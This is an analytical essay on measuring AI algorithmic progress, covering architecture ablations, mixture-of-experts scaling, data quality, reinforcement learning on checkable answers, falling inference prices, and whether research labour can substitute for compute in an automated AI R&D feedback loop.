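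If these gains multiplied, the three scale-dependent changes would account for 86 to 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, almost the same share as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a team member's account of the work, puts the scale-dependent share of the historical gain at perhaps 99 per cent. However, the published comparisons are rough. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in much more than their use of experts.

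Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one technique at a time to a baseline model and compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. Multi-query attention, one of the techniques they tested, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with fewer transfers to and from memory.

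| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one, as the classification predicts. A lab that tested them only on the smaller model would have rejected both. FlashAttention barely reduced the number of training steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

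The lower half of the table fits the classification less well. The supposedly scale-independent techniques gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these techniques would contribute almost nothing at the frontier. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before training was complete. Josephson cites the 3.5-fold gain as evidence that progress could continue with constant hardware, but the result for the larger model weakens that case.

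The table's losses and gains are also inconsistent for two techniques. Sparse attention lowered the larger model's loss to 3.418, from the baseline's 3.542, but its reported gain is 0.96. By the study's definition, a technique that beats the baseline within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1. The same problem affects multi-query attention, whose loss was 3.535. If the losses are right, both techniques already helped slightly at 110 million parameters, and their benefits depend more on scale than the reported gains suggest.

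### Mixture-of-experts at larger scales

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of at most 2x. They base this estimate on earlier studies, most of which found a gain of 2x or less, and hold the number of experts fixed. Newer experiments indicate that the gain is larger and grows with compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to compare mixture-of-experts designs with dense ones. Efficiency improved steadily as they activated a smaller fraction of the experts for each token, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest they tried. For any design, the advantage over a dense model also grew with the compute budget. With about 3 per cent of the experts active, their fitted formula gives a roughly 7-fold efficiency gain over a dense model at 10^22 FLOP, and the gain rises by roughly a quarter with every tenfold increase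 in compute.

Most of these experiments used at most 3×10^20 FLOP, so the team tested the prediction with a larger pair of models. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters, and the sparse model had 17.5 billion, of which only 0.85 billion were active for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, the sparse model had a slightly lower loss despite using about a seventh of the compute. However, FLOP counts leave out memory, and the sparse model's parameters take up nearly three times as much of it as the dense model's.

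In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues likewise found that the advantage over dense models widens as model size and training budget grow. Forethought derives a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP from their results, well above Tian and colleagues' estimate at 100 times that compute, so the size of the effect is unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. Under those conditions, the gain would stay the same at every scale.

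If the gain from mixture-of-experts does grow with scale, the reconstruction needs two corrections. Moving even a twofold gain into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share from 88 to about 97 per cent. Progress measured against dense transformers would also rise from zero to roughly 15 per cent a year, even without any new invention, based on the formula of Tian and colleagues and compute growing 4.2-fold a year.

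### Byrnes, Amodei and double counting

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the ablations to argue that the core learning method has improved little since the transformer. He estimates a gain of less than 10 times between 2018 and early 2026, excluding the gains from the transformer and from correctly balancing model size and data. He allows up to 3 times for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 times for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 times for changes they left out. The overall gain amounts to about 30 per cent a year.

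Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a far higher figure in 2025, guessing that the total gain was about 4 times a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. He wrote that laboratories regularly find gains of 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years and finds this implausible.

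Part of the gap comes from treating the current rate as constant. Amodei contrasted his figure of 4 times a year with a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and said that progress had probably sped up. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then climbed smoothly to 4 by 2025, the gain over seven years would be about 330-fold, which is still more than 30 times Byrnes's own estimate. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up so much, since the easiest improvements should have come first. A commenter replied that far more researchers now work on the problem.

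Byrnes attributes much of the remainder to double counting. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips. Communication between them becomes harder, and the chips fall from 60 to 40 per cent of their peak speed. Its engineers then rewrite the software and restore the 60 per cent. The company now performs twice as many operations as before, but if it credits the engineers with a gain of 1.5 times and the chips with a gain of 2, it will claim a threefold improvement. The same error can arise when engineers adapt training to the low-precision arithmetic of a new chip and the saving is counted as both better software and better hardware.

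Published figures support the premise. A commenter on the essay listed the share of peak speed that large training projects had reported: 30 per cent in 2019, 38 to 55 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers have mostly kept pace with the difficulty of larger clusters, and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Yet counting a recovery from 40 to 60 per cent as a gain every year would produce a 17-fold improvement over seven years, even though the share never went above 60 per cent.

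The charge applies less clearly to Amodei than to people who use his number. He defined an improvement by the cost of reaching a given score on a task and explicitly included running a model more efficiently on its hardware, so the engineers' work counts. But a forecaster who multiplies his fourfold annual improvement by the fivefold annual growth in training compute counts that work twice, because the growth in compute already includes whatever share of peak speed the engineers achieved.

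The two men also measure different things. Byrnes's 10 times covers only the core learning method, and he counts better data, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and reinforcement learning separately. Amodei's example of performance was a score on coding tasks, which better data can raise without much effect on the ability to predict ordinary text. Byrnes's narrow estimate has more public evidence behind it, although he says he has no experience of training language models and guessed the allowance for untested changes. Amodei knows of methods that outsiders cannot examine, but this also means they cannot check his figure.

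Nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 per year. He suggests that the rest comes from factors of 5 for the learning method, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data, but these are guesses he chose to fit the total. Nanochat's training also takes only about 3×10^19 FLOP. Rebalancing model size and data gains almost nothing at that scale, so the comparison misses most of the gains from changes that help more in larger runs.

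## Data, reinforcement learning and reasoning time

In a rough breakdown of nanochat, Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes more of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 to better data than to any other factor.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 25% |
| Engineering optimisation | 2.5× | 14% |
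| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The hardware factor of about 6 assumes that a dollar buys 30 per cent more operations every year for seven years (1.3^7 ≈ 6), but Byrnes guessed the other three factors. He expects a large data factor because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a far more carefully selected collection of educational pages. Training on such pages helps a model do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

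### Better training data

The simplest way to improve training data is to filter it. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019 much like GPT-2's training text, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages with enough Reddit upvotes. UltraFineWeb, a 2025 collection, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Developers also buy new data. They pay scientists, doctors and other experts to write difficult questions with worked answers, and they commission copies of websites such as Amazon where models can practise tasks. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025.

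A third source is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes, such as new exercises or rephrased versions of existing documents. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can greatly reduce training compute. According to Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction for a developer who already has BERT, but one who had to train BERT first would use 103 per cent of BERT's training compute in total.

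### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Its architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3's results with Llama 2's data would have taken many orders of magnitude more compute. He says his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence.

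Millidge's explanation also implies that the measured gain depends on which abilities people choose to test. Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, and Millidge suspects it would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

Millidge proposed checking this directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small experiment of this kind. The team took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale,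 data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

The team concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But independent efficiency gains would multiply to about 44-fold, while the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. By these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 data would have gained little more than 1.2-fold from the 2025 recipe. Noise in the tests may explain part of the discrepancy.

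The experiment is also a rough check on the nanochat breakdown, since both start from GPT-2's recipe and use similar text and similar amounts of compute. Byrnes's guesses for algorithms and data multiply to a factor of 40 over seven years. The experiment's joint rate would give a factor of about 24, which would mean that engineering contributed somewhat more than he guessed.

Neither result transfers easily to frontier models. Small models can absorb only a little text, so they benefit greatly from careful selection. Large models can absorb much more, so a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, much research on models has gone into making larger training runs possible, and comparisons at a small, fixed amount of compute cannot measure that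 progress.

Some evidence counts against Millidge's claim. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with this task. If the study's rate of 2.7 times a year is even roughly right, data cannot explain most of it. Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress. But he thinks better data is the more natural explanation for the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. He doubts that either data or scale-dependent changes alone can explain the measured rates.

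Comparisons between published models rarely show whether better algorithms or different data explain a model's advantage. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Finding out which explanation is right would require retraining the models with their datasets swapped.

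The categories also overlap. When a program improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, a better algorithm produces better data. Similarly, collections of mathematics problems with checkable answers were much less useful before researchers knew how to use them for reinforcement learning.

### The supply of human text

Most of the collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment are subsets of Common Crawl, a finite public archive of web pages, and filtering out more pages can improve each collection only so far.

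The scaling law shows how quickly demand for text grows. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the best number of training tokens is proportional to

C^(0.3478/(0.3478 + 0.3658)) ≈ C^0.49

If compute grows fivefold a year, the ideal amount of training text grows by a factor of 5^0.49, or about 2.2, a year. By this formula, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, should use roughly 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3 used 14.8 trillion. Many developers want more text than the formula gives, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that frontier models get up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of training.

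The supply of human writing does not double every year, so developers must repeat text, accept worse text or generate their own. The experiment did not test how far synthetic text can extend the supply without harming the model, and that question remains open. These figures also cannot be used to predict when text will run out, because developers do not publish how much usable material they hold privately.

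### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on human text, but it requires problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or programming tasks graded by tests.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The training procedure subtracts this average from each score, giving +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need harder problems as a model improves.

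Only the final answer affects the score in this example, so training encourages any intermediate steps that tend to lead to correct answers. These steps have become very long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplies the token count by another 10 to 20.

The first reasoning models needed little compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6×10^23 FLOP, costing about $1 million, for this stage of training R1, roughly 20 per cent of the compute for pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, a related model. Microsoft used less than 0.01 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning, but it had first trained that model on reasoning written by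 OpenAI's o3-mini.

Reinforcement learning compute could grow very fast because it started small. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, four months earlier, and almost certainly meant reinforcement learning compute alone. A stage that takes 1 per cent of a training budget can grow about a hundredfold before it matches the rest of the budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

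### The measured gain from reasoning

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to find the compute at which an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score. They then divided that figure by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model was probably built, which gave the compute-equivalent gain. For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

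Estimates of the gain from reasoning ranged from 1 to 100 times across three tests of science and mathematics and a similar comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The central value was about 10, slightly more than the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer. The starting models are uncertain. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements besides reasoning. The curve also ignores other progress in pre-training, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

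The gain varies between tasks. Claude's gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics competition test, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models improved by more than five percentage points on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of them. They did little better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. Whether a task has checkable answers may explain much of this pattern, but not all of it, since reasoning models also led on a test of open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, so the results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work.

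### Paying for the gain at every use

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, but part of the improvement comes from longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed the gain roughly equally to training and thinking time. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, considers inference compute more important. Ho and Berg's figure for training includes some extra inference, because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord estimated how the newer model would score with the same number of tokens as the older one, and attributed the rest of its improvement to longer reasoning.

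| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. On MATH level 5, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers.

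These percentages don't measure how much of the progress would have happened without the new training. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning well, and the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement therefore depended on both the training and the extra tokens, much as the gain from a scale-dependent architecture depends on compute. Ord's calculation is most useful for showing how much computation the improvement requires each time the model is used.

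### Falling prices and distillation

That cost falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collected language model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens of reasoning models that a price per token would miss. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about two years on the science test and 17 months on the mathematics test.

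Competition and better hardware explain part of the fall. To remove the effect of profit margins, the study looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found a 4.6-fold annual fall on GPQA Diamond. Hardware costs for the same performance fell by 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of 3.2 a year for better algorithms in the broad sense, including better data, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The result depends on the choice of models. When the study included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, the same calculation gave 0.85, which implies no progress.

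Even so, the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* also estimated how quickly scores improved at a constant price. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year before adjusting for price and by 0.68 after, so higher spending accompanied about half of the progress. On OTIS Mock AIME, the adjustment reduced the yearly gain by only about 15 per cent.

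The mathematics result and Ord's estimate, which credited inference with 92 per cent of the gain on the same test, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Ord compared two models from one company a few months apart, while the price study covered the whole market over 19 months. Long reasoning can produce most of an improvement when it first appears, and the same score can later become cheap to reach.

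Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason prices fall. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single improvement when developers adopt it, not a continuing one. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil an older frontier model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another might later distil a better frontier model into one with 40 billion. The two small models may perform equally well, because the second model's better teacher makes up for its smaller size. Prices can then keep falling even if the distillation technique stays the same.

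This is plausible, but nobody has measured distillation's share. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell faster for better models, about 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, but it mentions distillation and mixture-of-experts only as possible reasons. If Byrnes is right, cheaper models depend on continued progress in expensive ones, and a slowdown at the frontier would eventually slow the fall in prices.

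His explanation also casts doubt on an apparent agreement between studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that the threefold annual gain in inference is close to published rates for pre-training, and concludes that the two kinds of measurement agree. If distillation drives the inference gain and changes in architecture or scale drive the pre-training gain, the similar rates are a coincidence.

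### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord also doubts that much more reinforcement learning will be affordable. OpenAI's charts for o1 show its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase added 30 points in the first case and about 16 in the second. Ord rounds the second gain to half the first and concludes that matching the improvement from a 100-fold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

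Ord extends the comparison to pre-training, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much inference achieves the same improvement as 100 times as much training. Ord doubles the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, and estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. He calls this an educated guess, and the errors in its two conversion rates compound.

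Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher. Other critics argue that the jump in reasoning length was a one-off and that later gains will come more from training. Public data cannot easily settle this because each new generation of reasoning models also includes other improvements.

Controlled experiments give a more detailed picture. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to study how the share of mathematics problems a model solves rises with reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they fitted this curve:

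R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91 per cent of the possible gain. Another tenfold increase raises this to 99 per cent, so further compute can add almost nothing.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results up to 100,000 hours. The predictions were close, though over a modest range. Keeping the chips busier let the model reach much the same ceiling sooner, whereas more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that runs only small tests may choose the wrong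 method.

These results support Ord's pessimism only when the model and problem set stay the same. Longer answers and larger training batches raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. A larger starting model helped even more. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a mixture-of-experts model matched the smaller model's results with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore not a constant, because the slope depends on the method, the starting model and how close a run is to its ceiling. But the results also mean that reinforcement learning cannot simply replace pre-training, because it works better on a model that pre-training has made stronger.

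### GPT-5 and the acceleration since 2024

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI probably spent less compute on training it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses round numbers for illustration. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new reasoning methods could reach similar performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training, at about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, more problems for reinforcement learning and more time than OpenAI had under competitive pressure.

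tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used the eight Llama 3 models to estimate how scores rise with compute and found that GPT-4.5 met or exceeded the trend, so GPT-4.5 was not a sign that pre-training had stopped working. Its problem was that competitors had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You told the news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

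The usual division of progress between compute and algorithms gives odd results when a newer model uses less training compute than an older one. Suppose GPT-5 used half of GPT-4.5's training compute but had five times its effective compute, which would mean that efficiency rose tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would contribute ln(10)/ln(5), or 143 per cent of the gain, and compute would contribute minus 43 per cent. But the tenfold rise would include the effects of expert-written problems, longer answers and the results of many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

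Progress sped up during the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which places many tests on one scale, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete shows a 40 per cent acceleration from October 2024. However, the timing fits only loosely, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index. The index scores from before 2023 are also especially uncertain.

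Epoch AI also calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The difference overstates what reasoning contributed, because developers moved much of their effort and their best new methods to reasoning models. But the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year would bring the score to 165 two years later. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

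Training compute probably doesn't explain the first part of this acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, far below the trend of fivefold growth a year for the largest training runs.

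## How much the search for better algorithms depends on compute

Final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The other 90 per cent went to experiments, broadly defined to include any training that did not feed directly into a released model.

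Laboratories spend this much because they often can't tell from a small test whether an idea will improve a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others look useless until models are large enough. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. If large tests are necessary, hiring more researchers without buying more compute will achieve little, and slower growth in compute will also slow the improvement of algorithms.

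### What past inventions required

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours.

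Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking the result doesn't require training a whole model. But some still need a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more FLOP than GPT-2's training took, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. But the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP. If that continues, the median innovation will use about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took.

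These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale. The 28 hours cover the transformer's invention, but not the much larger runs that showed it kept its advantage as models grew. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His results are therefore good evidence that people can invent important methods with little compute, but weaker evidence that a laboratory can identify the best ones without using much more.

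### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

- yearly improvement in algorithms = θ·A^φ·F^λ
- F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, which combines experiment compute, K, with research labour, L. The weight γ sets how important compute is. A is the quality of existing algorithms, and φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of finding more. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. θ is a constant.

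The remaining symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon add almost nothing unless they get more compute.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same.

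- easy substitution (σ = 2): F = (0.5 + 0.5·√10)² ≈ 4.3
- hard substitution (σ = 0.5): F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

The gap widens as the workforce grows.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 2.00 |

With hard substitution, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers join.

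Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. In 27 yearly observations, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more compute per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58.

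They then repeated the estimate, this time measuring compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each FLOP had become cheaper, but an experiment of that size had become more expensive because models grew faster than prices fell. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

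The data don't show which measure is right, and both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The ratio's size doesn't affect σ, but holding it constant also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, even though the second estimate is about how companies choose that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices another way.

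Barnett's trend is an indirect check on whether the compute for useful experiments has to grow as fast as the compute for the largest training runs. If so, experiment compute should have grown about fivefold a year, twice the rate he found. But published papers rarely include the largest experiments, so the gap may be smaller inside the laboratories.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Laboratories could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still. In a 2025 essay on this debate, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also called for experiments.

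### Larger runs make better methods easier to notice

Compute can also reduce the skill needed to make a discovery. In its essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought points out that a new method has to beat an old one that people have already tuned carefully. If the new method's advantage grows with scale, a larger test makes it easier to see.

The transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM is about 14 times at 10^17 FLOP and 650 times at 10^23. If a poor implementation of the transformer wasted nine-tenths of its compute, the measured gain in the small test would be only 1.4 times, which better tuning of the LSTM might cancel out. The gain in the large test would still be 65 times. Bigger experiments therefore partly replace what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas deserve more work.

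Forethought concludes that attempts to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing would probably fail, because researchers would find the important methods anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers could run out of new methods that work well at the existing scale, and progress would be slower than the historical record suggests. But Forethought also suggests that training runs of 10^32 FLOP might make many more good methods available than runs of 10^27 do, in which case progress with training runs fixed at 10^32 FLOP could be faster than in the past.

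### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

The dependence on compute matters especially if AI systems take over the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress could then accelerate without new chips. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the hardware that trained a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. If each copy could do a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow enormously. Its discoveries would let the same chips run more copies, or better ones, which would make further discoveries.

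Diminishing returns work against this feedback, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson compare the two forces using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The next doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but the AI workforce has also doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

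2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The threshold is r = 1, where progress continues at a constant exponential rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and a 32-fold improvement takes about ten months. If r is 3, each takes 37 per cent less time, and the same improvement takes about two and a half months.

Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of r from past progress: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill found central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in that paper that, at those values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within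 about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way.

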